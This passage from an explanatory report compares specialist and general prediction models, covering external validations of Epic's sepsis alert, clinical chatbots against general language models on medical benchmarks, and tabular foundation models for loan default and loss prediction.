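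The paper contradicts itself on calibration. Its test uses the probability the model gave each patient who died of surviving past their actual date of death. If the predictions are right, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. According to the results section, GPT-5.6-Sol failed this test for every cancer in both groups, while the forest passed for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD and for pancreatic cancer in Providence. According to the discussion, the forest was not well calibrated in Providence, and GPT-5.6-Sol was well calibrated there for colorectal and prostate cancer. The forests were well calibrated in MSK-CHORD according to both sections, so that finding seems safe to use. For Providence, neither model's survival probabilities should be relied on without a fresh check against the hospital's own patients.

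## Epic's sepsis alert in hospitals that did not build it

The specialist models that did well on hospital records were trained and tested on patients from the same hospital, an advantage that is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Many hospitals instead buy a model that someone else trained on other hospitals' patients. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems offers with its electronic records software and which hundreds of American hospitals installed.

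Sepsis is an out-of-control response to infection that damages the body's own organs. More than 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave for hospice care (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022, *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*). Early antibiotics save lives, but no single test confirms it, and in its first hours sepsis resembles many other illnesses.

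The first version of the model is a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs fitted in a way that keeps the weights small. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Every 15 minutes, the program calculates a score from 0 to 100 using inputs that include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medication. Aquino, writing for the pathologists' magazine *CAP Today*, describes one hospital where a score of 6 in the emergency department, or 8 on a ward, opens a pop-up window. The clinician can open a set of sepsis orders, or record that the symptoms don't fit or that treatment is already under way.

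### The test at Michigan Medicine

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's sepsis scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

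At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%). Staff would have had to assess about eight patients for each true case, even if they responded only to a patient's first alert. If they reassessed a patient every time the score crossed the threshold, the figure would be 109, according to Healthcare Innovation.

Doctors already knew about many of the 843 cases. Only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so the alert fired in about 38 hospital stays for each one in which it could have corrected a delay.

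Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* covered Epic's response, which concerned how hospitals choose the alert threshold. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The AUROC accounts for every possible threshold, so choosing a different one would not have raised it from 0.63.

### Different patients and different definitions

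Some of the gap probably comes from distribution shift between hospitals. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

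The signs of sepsis can vary even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that white blood cell counts did not distinguish septic patients from others in some departments. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was the only measurement associated with sepsis in all nine departments. A model with one fixed set of weights can't adapt to these differences.

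Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

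A later study of Epic's second version shows the size of this effect most clearly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and the same model scores. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 under Medicare's definition to 5,832 under Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. The AUROC was 0.94 under Medicare's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's.

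None of these definitions necessarily marks when a warning would be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model could therefore predict Sepsis-3 several hours ahead and still give its warning too late.

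### Inputs that reveal a doctor's suspicion

The third problem is that some of the model's inputs reflect what clinicians already think. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. Once the order is in the record, the score rises at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 3:00. In a retrospective test, this would count as 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

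Evidence of this appeared two years before the Michigan study. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) tested the model in five Colorado hospitals, reported an AUROC of 0.73 and called the model moderately accurate. One of the researchers was an Epic employee. But the model's score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis.

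*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem directly using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

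| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerted stays that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC in the first row comes from Michigan and is higher than any Epic had reported, so differences between patients can't fully explain the model's poor result there. Changing which scores are counted changes the AUROC by far more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

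In the last row, the Epic model did no better than guessing, but its reliance on clinicians' orders may be only part of the reason. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. So perhaps 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from the difficulty of predicting sepsis with so little early data, and the other 0.06 from its reliance on orders.

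The calculation also puts both models at somewhat of a disadvantage. It uses each patient's highest score, and patients with sepsis typically had only a few hours of scores before the cut-off. Patients who never had sepsis or a relevant order had scores from their entire stay, which gave them many more chances of a high score. This may be why the AUROC was below 0.5.

Results from two emergency departments in Houston also suggest that the alerts often came too late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits and found a median warning time of zero minutes. The model raised 7,183 alerts, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of those visits, or about one case for every 13 alerts.

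### The second version

Epic began developing a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in 2022. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees and the Sepsis-3 definition. According to company documents obtained by STAT for *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommends that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

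The new version is better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 visits at four health systems that had trained the new version locally, while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With both set to catch 60% of cases, staff would assess four to eight flagged patients per true case using the new version and seven to 14 using the old one. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

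There are two reasons to discount these figures a little. The alerts were live, and Sepsis-3 counts only patients who receive cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could prompt the orders that made a patient count as a case. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests this effect was small. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the sepsis cases.

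Dutta and colleagues avoided the first problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Their locally trained model at Mass General Brigham had an AUROC of 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. This is the fairer figure to compare with the original 0.63 from the 2021 Michigan study, which included only admitted patients. The AUROC of 0.89 for all their patients overstates the improvement, because about two thirds of them went home from the emergency department. Very few of those had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the others.

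Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before clinicians acted. This is true for antibiotic and blood culture orders under Sepsis-3. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, so performance may still depend partly on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

It is less clear how much local training contributed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local training at three Boston-area hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range for the locally trained models. The improvement may come more from the new sepsis definition and the tree-based model than from local training. Settling this would require testing versions with and without local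 training on the same patients.

Local data are still essential for choosing the threshold. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, even though all four had trained the model locally. The scores also can't be read as probabilities. Dutta and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.05, worse than the 0.03 from predicting zero risk for everyone. Recalibration could fix this but wouldn't reduce the number of false alarms at a given sensitivity.

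False alarms remain common because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the new version had its best AUROC, about 18 of every 1,000 visits studied involved sepsis. A threshold that catches 60% of those 18 visits flags 11 of them. It also flags 4% of the other 982, or 39 visits, so only about one in five flagged visits involves sepsis.

The burden looks heavier to a nurse who has to respond to each alert. Tuttle and colleagues calculated six false alerts for each true one when they used each patient's highest score. When they checked each hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy, lowered it to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

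### Effects on patients

A model that ranks patients poorly can still help them if its alerts speed up treatment. When MetroHealth tested Epic's first version in its emergency department, patients whose clinicians saw the alerts received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) reviewed 18 studies of emergency-department sepsis alerts of all kinds and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system than without one.

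Several competing tools have been in use long enough to have prospective results. Wong and colleagues (2026) judge the new Epic model's AUROC generally lower than those reported for three of them, COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch, though the figures come from different patients. Studies of COMPOSER and TREWS in routine use reported fewer deaths. The COMPOSER study compared patients before and after the tool was introduced, and the TREWS study compared patients by whether clinicians confirmed their alerts quickly. Neither study assigned patients at random, so other differences in care may explain part of the difference in deaths.

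### Why the failure was hard to see

The Epic model had a single purpose, but its users still could not see when it failed. A missed case produced no alert, and a late alert looked correct because the patient did have sepsis. Hospitals could discover these failures only by comparing stored scores with patient outcomes and the times of clinicians' orders. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them internally. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

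A local test also has to measure whether the model reacts before doctors do. The Colorado researchers tested the model on their own patients, but an AUROC based on billing codes made the model look fairly good even though it often reacted after the doctors.

Defenders of specialist models can reply that researchers were able to expose this failure because the task was so narrow. The model produced one number for one stated outcome, so the Michigan team could count its hits and misses over 38,455 stays. An assistant that summarises notes, suggests drugs and answers questions would be much harder to test this way, since each task needs its own standard of success. This is a good argument, although sepsis was less well defined than it implies. The argument also supports restricting a model's output rather than specialising its training, since a hospital could run the same test on a general language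 model that gave only a probability of sepsis.

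## Language models specialised for medicine against general ones

Epic's sepsis model only estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, whereas clinical chatbots answer almost any question a doctor types in, with a few paragraphs and a list of references. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that hundreds of thousands of American doctors use one. Two of the best known are OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Companies that sell clinical chatbots present them as safer than general chatbots, which sometimes invent facts.

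These products use a language model to answer questions from the whole of medicine, so they are not specialist models in the way that a sepsis alert is. When a doctor asks about the dose of a blood thinner in kidney failure, the program searches a library of guidelines, research papers and expert summaries. It adds the relevant passages to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer based on them. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* points out that the makers don't publish their base models or training methods, so the models may also have had some extra medical training, but they still cover the whole of medicine. Answering these questions is also a different task from forecasting, because the program can find the right dose in a guideline but can't look up whether a particular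 patient will be back in hospital within a month.

### The comparison in *Nature Medicine*

In June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine*. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) gives their methods, the referees' objections and the researchers' replies. The researchers, from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, used three tests: 500 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam; 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released with scoring rubrics; and 100 real queries that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT.

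| System | MedQA, correct answers | HealthBench, out of 100 | Real queries, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI search summary | – | – | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude's lead over OpenEvidence is three questions out of 500, which is effectively a tie. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger but less trustworthy, because OpenAI designed the test and the three general models being compared also graded the answers, by majority vote. One referee called this circular. Vishwanath and colleagues accepted that some bias could remain and now treat the real queries as their main evidence.

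They added the real queries only after referees criticised the first version of the paper. Twelve clinicians took part, and three of them scored each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. They often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.20. But all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful advice or invented facts, though 100 queries are too few to detect small differences in rare errors.

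UpToDate's low score may largely reflect its refusals. It declined to answer 19% of the queries, against 1–3% for OpenEvidence and the general models. If each refusal earned the lowest mark, UpToDate's average on the other queries would be about 3.7, as good as Gemini's. The clinicians' written comments on poor answers also support this explanation. They exclude refusals and contain 20 criticisms of UpToDate, 21 of GPT-5.2 and 19 of Claude. A tool that refuses when it lacks good sources could be safer than one that always answers, but only if it refuses the questions it would have got wrong.

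OpenEvidence received 52 criticisms, including 15 for incomplete content, 13 for disorganised answers and 12 for omitting safety-critical information. Each of the general models had between two and four such omissions. OpenEvidence's lowest mark was for clarity, and Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The criticisms only partly support this, because many concerned missing information.

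### Objections and opposite results

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper and apologise publicly. The company's main scientific objection was that the general models could have seen the public questions and answers during training. That is a good reason to discount the MedQA and HealthBench results, but it doesn't apply to the private queries, on which the general models also led. OpenEvidence has also relied on such exams itself. It earlier advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam, as Kucharski recalls in *Benchmark bickering*, and in September 2026 it announced a score of 100% on MedQA for a new model (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

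The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing in-house product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the university required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. The researchers had released their scoring rubric and some sample queries, but not the full set.

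A more serious problem is that the researchers questioned the two groups differently. They reached the general models through programming interfaces but typed every question for the clinical tools into a web page, because the makers offered no other access. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues later tested some clinical products both ways in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). The products did worse in every case when the questions were typed by hand, though the two rounds of testing were at slightly different times. The *Nature Medicine* study also used some OpenEvidence answers from September 2025, while all the general models' answers were from February 2026.

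Within weeks, another comparison gave the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. They found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, with the rest tied. OpenEvidence also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy and four other measures. But OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Its lead was smaller among the doctors without accounts.

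In both studies, doctors had originally put the questions to the kind of system that won. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in the OpenEvidence set were far longer. Doctors probably learn what each system is good at and choose which one to ask accordingly, which would give each system an advantage on questions from its own users.

Feng and colleagues included 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence led on those as well, although it had trailed by at least 14 points on HealthBench in the *Nature Medicine* study. The general models in Feng and colleagues' study were mostly newer, so their age can't explain the reversal. The grading method is a likelier explanation, because the doctors in that study chose the better of two answers, while the graders in the *Nature Medicine* study checked each answer against a rubric.

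Wu and colleagues' own test is better evidence, because its questions did not come from users of either system. It used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 reworded versions. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. In the July 2026 results that Palmer reports, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence but not UpToDate, made potentially severe errors in 2.9–5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9–24.6% for the general models. Rewording the cases also lowered the clinical tools' scores less than the general models'.

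More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a system that lists more of the necessary actions has an advantage. When the researchers used a prompt that encouraged complete answers, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, though the clinical tools stayed ahead. Part of the original gap therefore came from the prompt, and any hospital can write its own.

The medical systems also did better on realistic cases in a newer test, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). OpenEvidence scored 0.447 on real-world scenarios, compared with 0.345 for the best of eight general models, but it ranked seventh out of ten on standardised scenarios.

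Retrieval also gives doctors sources to check. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 OpenEvidence citations and confirmed none as invented. They did not test whether the cited papers supported the sentences citing them. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes misread research and a dangerously high drug dose in OpenEvidence's answers.

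Medical retrieval and instructions probably reduce omissions in specialist-type consultations, but the evidence that either specialised or general models are better overall is weak. None of these comparisons measured calibration. OpenEvidence now gives its answers a letter grade based partly on the design and strength of the cited studies, but this grade is not an estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

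### Overconfidence after training on medical text

Another way to specialise a pretrained language model is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a particular kind, in this case medical text. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine.

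The first task was to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model was right 76.1% of the time and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The second task was to identify whether a term in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson would not understand. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

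UltraMedical was more overconfident than the general model on both tasks. When it assigned a high probability to an answer, that answer was correct less often than the probability implied. On the jargon task, among the cases that only one of the two models got wrong, the average gap between the scores of the two possible answers was 3.04 for UltraMedical's errors and 1.64 for the general model's. Converted to probabilities at a temperature of 1, these gaps correspond to about 95% and 84% confidence in the wrong answer.

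In nearly all of its errors in those cases, UltraMedical labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet", as jargon. These errors are less serious than they appear, because the model's answers matched the experts' original judgement. Experts had marked every term in the dataset as difficult for someone with a seventh-grade education, and Keng and Sun then used an automatic comparison with dictionary definitions to reclassify some terms as ordinary language. The definition task doesn't have this problem, so it gives better evidence of overconfidence.

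The study shows that a hospital shouldn't assume a medical version's probabilities are more reliable than the original's. It can't show that medical training generally harms calibration, because it covers only one pair of small models and UltraMedical's training differed in more than its subject matter.

### Lang1 and the value of outcome labels

Oermann's group at NYU Langone has also built a model that beats general ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens of the hospital's own records and 627 billion tokens of internet text, as described in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025). They then fine-tuned it on notes labelled with what happened to each patient. Their benchmark, ReMedE, covers five tasks. Its test notes date from 2024, more than a year after the training notes end. The table gives the AUROC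 of the version with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Death in hospital | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Length of stay | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Burden of chronic illness | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Refusal of the claim by the insurer | 0.43 | 0.87 |

Before fine-tuning, Lang1 performed close to chance, despite pretraining on the hospital's records. The larger general models predicted death better, and the best scored 0.942 without any local labels. On the other four tasks, no zero-shot model scored above 0.717. After fine-tuning, Lang1 beat the best zero-shot score by only 0.017 on death but by 0.237 on insurance refusals. MedJev's results showed the same division between tasks that depend on severity of illness and tasks that depend on local practice.

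The comparison favours Lang1 because it was fine-tuned, on up to 362,259 labelled notes for readmission alone, while the general models were tested zero-shot. The general models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are now well out of date. GPT-4o was at a further disadvantage because the researchers estimated its probabilities by counting its answers over ten runs. This gives only 11 possible values, too few to rank patients well when the outcome is rare.

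For a fairer comparison, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two general models on the same kind of labels, one about the size of Lang1 and one 70 times larger. Lang1 still led by 0.036 to 0.068. They fine-tuned the larger model with a method that takes less compute and changes few of its weights, so full fine-tuning might have reduced Lang1's lead. Lang1 was also well calibrated after fine-tuning.

Lang1's advantage carried over to another hospital. Fine-tuned only on NYU's readmissions, it scored 0.664 on patients from Boston, compared with 0.608 for a general model of similar size given the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Lang1 on Boston's own patients raised its score only to 0.677, so most of the drop from 0.77 at NYU came from the Boston data being harder to predict from or having fewer labels, rather than from a failure to transfer.

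Fine-tuning for one outcome can make a model worse at predicting another. When Lang1 was fine-tuned only on insurance refusals, its AUROC for death fell to 0.30, so it tended to rank patients who died as lower risk than those who survived. A hospital that reused this model to predict death without testing it first would get dangerously misleading predictions. When Lang1 was trained on all five tasks together, its AUROC was 0.95 for death and 0.88 for insurance refusals.

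For readmission, fine-tuning on outcomes raised Lang1's AUROC by 0.29. Pretraining contributed much less, since a network given the same labels but no pretraining finished only 0.07 below Lang1, and that gap reflects the benefit of internet text as well as hospital records. The hospital's records do seem to help, since Lang1 beat general models fine-tuned on the same tasks, but they were of little use for prediction until the researchers added outcomes. A hospital with many labelled cases could therefore get most of the benefit by fine-tuning an existing general model, and avoid the roughly $180,000 that Jiang and colleagues estimate for pretraining Lang1.

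## Predicting loan defaults and losses

Lang1 needed many labelled cases to predict well, and large banks usually have them, because every loan ends in repayment or default. Bank records are also simpler than hospital records. They fit in a table with one row per borrower and columns for income, debts and past payments. Gradient-boosted trees have long been the strongest specialist models for such tables, and logistic regression is still a standard baseline. Tabular foundation models now compete with both.

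### Why the probabilities have to be right

As Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, a bank makes two main predictions about a loan. The probability of default is the chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a fixed period. The loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank will not recover if that happens. It is often close to zero for a mortgage, because the bank can sell the house, and can be close to 100% for an unsecured loan. Multiplying the two by the amount owed gives the expected loss:

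expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × amount owed

Suppose a bank has lent €100 million in 10,000 equal loans and loses 45% of each loan that defaults. The true risk of default is 3%, but the bank's model predicts 2%. The bank expects to lose 0.02 × 0.45 × €100 million = €900,000. It will lose about €1.35 million, 50% more than it expected.

Because of this error, the bank's provisions, the money it sets aside for expected losses, are €450,000 too low. If it adds 1.2 percentage points to its interest rates to cover defaults and leave a profit, it will expect to earn €300,000 but will lose €150,000. Under the international Basel rules, banks can also use their own estimates of default risk to work out how much capital they must hold, so this bank may hold too little to absorb its losses in a bad year.

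An error that leaves borrowers in the same order does not change the AUROC, and it would not harm a lender that simply accepts the safest 80% of applicants. Whether a bank needs good calibration therefore depends on how it uses the predictions.

### How a tabular foundation model uses the bank's records

TabPFN learns from artificial tables and then uses the bank's labelled rows as context. In pretraining, the developers hide the outcomes in some rows of each table and train the network to predict them from the other rows. They repeat this with millions of tables, each with different random rules of cause and effect, and then freeze the network's weights.

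When the bank adds a row for a new applicant, TabPFN-3 processes it together with the rows for past borrowers. The network compresses each row into a list of numbers, then uses attention, a calculation that determines how much each past borrower influences the prediction for the applicant. It outputs the applicant's probability of default.

In effect, the bank's rows are evidence about which rules produced them. If D stands for those rows, x for the applicant's details, y for the outcome and φ for a possible set of rules, the network learns to approximate

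p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, φ) × p(φ | D)

where the sum runs over all the sets of rules.

In a simplified example, the artificial tables come in only two kinds, equally common. In the first kind, 30% of borrowers with a missed payment default, and in the second, 10% do. The bank's records contain ten borrowers with a missed payment, three of whom defaulted. That result is 4.6 times as likely in the first kind of table, so the first kind gets a weight of 82% and the second gets 18%. For a new applicant with a missed payment, the predicted chance of default is 0.82 × 30% + 0.18 × 10%, or about 26%.

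If the true rate at this bank were 60%, the prediction could never exceed 30%, no matter how many borrowers the bank added. Real pretraining covers a vast range of rules, but Baesens and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the artificial tables and real borrowers can still harm accuracy and calibration.

A tabular foundation model conditions on labelled rows instead of fitting its parameters to them, as *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) explains. It is still fitted to the task in the sense that different past borrowers would give a different prediction. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, the 2025 *Nature* paper on TabPFN, calls TabPFN a learning algorithm that is itself learned. Because the model needs labelled cases, its good results don't show that a bank can do without its own data.

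### The comparison on 21 loan datasets

Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of defaults and 27 methods on seven datasets of losses. They tuned the specialist models, trying 20 configurations for each split of the data, and ran the foundation models with default settings. The table shows averages across datasets. R² is the share of the variation in losses that a model's predictions account for; predicting the average loss for every loan gives an R² of 0.

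| Measure | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic or linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults: AUROC | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| Defaults: Brier score (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.144 |
| Defaults: predicted minus actual rate, in percentage points | −1.42 | +1.27 | −0.08 |
| Losses: R² | 0.537 | 0.487 | 0.343 |
| Losses: average error, in percentage points of the debt | 15.5 | 17.3 | 21.3 |

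TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the best of the gradient-boosted trees, on 13 of the 14 default datasets and six of the seven loss datasets. Its lead on defaults was small, with a median of 0.01 in AUROC. Baesens and colleagues ran a Bayesian analysis that treated the two models as equivalent when they differed by less than 0.01. It gave a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better and a 43% probability that the two are equivalent.

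Other tabular foundation models did much worse. Mitra, from a different developer, had an R² of 0.166 for losses, the lowest of all 27 methods. The original TabPFN ranked near the bottom for defaults. A bank can't assume that a model will predict well just because it is a tabular foundation model.

TabPFN-3's lead was generally larger on small datasets. Its AUROC was 4.5% higher than CatBoost's on a dataset of 5,960 home-equity loans but 0.4% higher on one of 150,000 borrowers. CatBoost did better on a default dataset of 307,511 loans and on the largest loss dataset. Baesens and colleagues cut large datasets down in steps to separate the effect of size from other differences. They also removed defaulters to imitate portfolios in which default is rare.

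| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, 750 borrowers (AUROC) | 0.700 | 0.677 |
| Defaults, 30,000 borrowers (AUROC) | 0.763 | 0.754 |
| Losses, 130 loans (R²) | 0.449 | 0.325 |
| Losses, 4,600 loans (R²) | 0.576 | 0.550 |
| Defaults at a rate of 15% (AUROC) | 0.783 | 0.770 |
| Defaults at a rate of 0.25% (AUROC) | 0.718 | 0.683 |

These tests are good evidence that pretraining helps most when a bank has few loans or few defaults. The size of the advantage is less certain, because CatBoost ran with its standard settings and tuning might have closed some of the gap. The smallest dataset also has only about 59 defaulters left at a default rate of 0.25%, or about 12 in each test set.

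The largest gain on the full datasets may also be partly an artefact of how the data were prepared. On a set of 594 defaulted loans with 256 columns, TabPFN-3's R² was 49.5% higher than CatBoost's. The researchers compressed wide tables into at most 99 columns before giving them to any model, and each new column mixed many of the original ones. This could put tree models such as CatBoost at a disadvantage, because they split on one column at a time. However, CatBoost won on the dataset of 307,511 loans, which had 120 columns before compression.

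The more serious limitation is that Baesens and colleagues split the loans at random instead of by date. A bank trains on past loans and uses the model on future ones, possibly in a recession. General benchmarks also don't test how models perform when conditions change. *TabArena* (2025) also found that tabular foundation models dominate on small datasets, but it leaves out data that change over time. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* describes a benchmark of 189 tasks in which recent foundation models win about 83% of the time, but that benchmark also assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution.

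### Default rates that are too low

TabPFN-3 had the best Brier score but predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. The average default rate in these datasets was 22%, so the relative error was roughly 6%, compared with one-third for the invented bank above. The same shortfall would be far more serious in a portfolio with a true default rate of 3%, but the study doesn't show whether the error shrinks as defaults become rarer.

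An error of this kind barely changes the Brier score. Lowering every correct probability by 1.42 percentage points adds only 0.0002 (0.0142²) to the score, whereas TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost by 0.008. A bank that chose its model by Brier score alone could therefore set aside too little money for losses. CatBoost tended to predict too many defaults, though not in every dataset. Baesens and colleagues suggest that a cautious risk manager might prefer this, but it would also make loans more expensive than necessary.

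Logistic regression was the worst of the three models at ranking borrowers by risk, but its average predicted default rate was almost exactly right. Banks often rank borrowers with one model and then set the level of risk in a separate calibration step, which should be able to correct TabPFN-3's bias. The study did not test this, and Baesens and colleagues leave open whether recalibration works when there are few defaults, the situation in which TabPFN-3 is most attractive.

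### Whether the models had seen the test data

Several of the loan datasets are public, so a foundation model might have been pretrained on them. Baesens and colleagues checked their 21 datasets against the published lists of pretraining data. TabPFN-3 and the next-best models were pretrained only on artificial tables. Two weaker models were also trained on real tables, and the check found one of the 21 datasets in Real-TabPFN's training data and reduced versions of two others in TabDPT's.

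Neither model appeared to benefit. On the dataset it had already been trained on, Real-TabPFN had an AUROC of 0.6277, compared with 0.6279 for the same model without the extra training on real tables. Developers may still have tuned their designs to popular public datasets, but that is unlikely to explain TabPFN-3's lead, because its largest gain in predicting defaults, 5.9%, came on a private dataset of 100,000 loans.

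### A hospital benchmark with a different result

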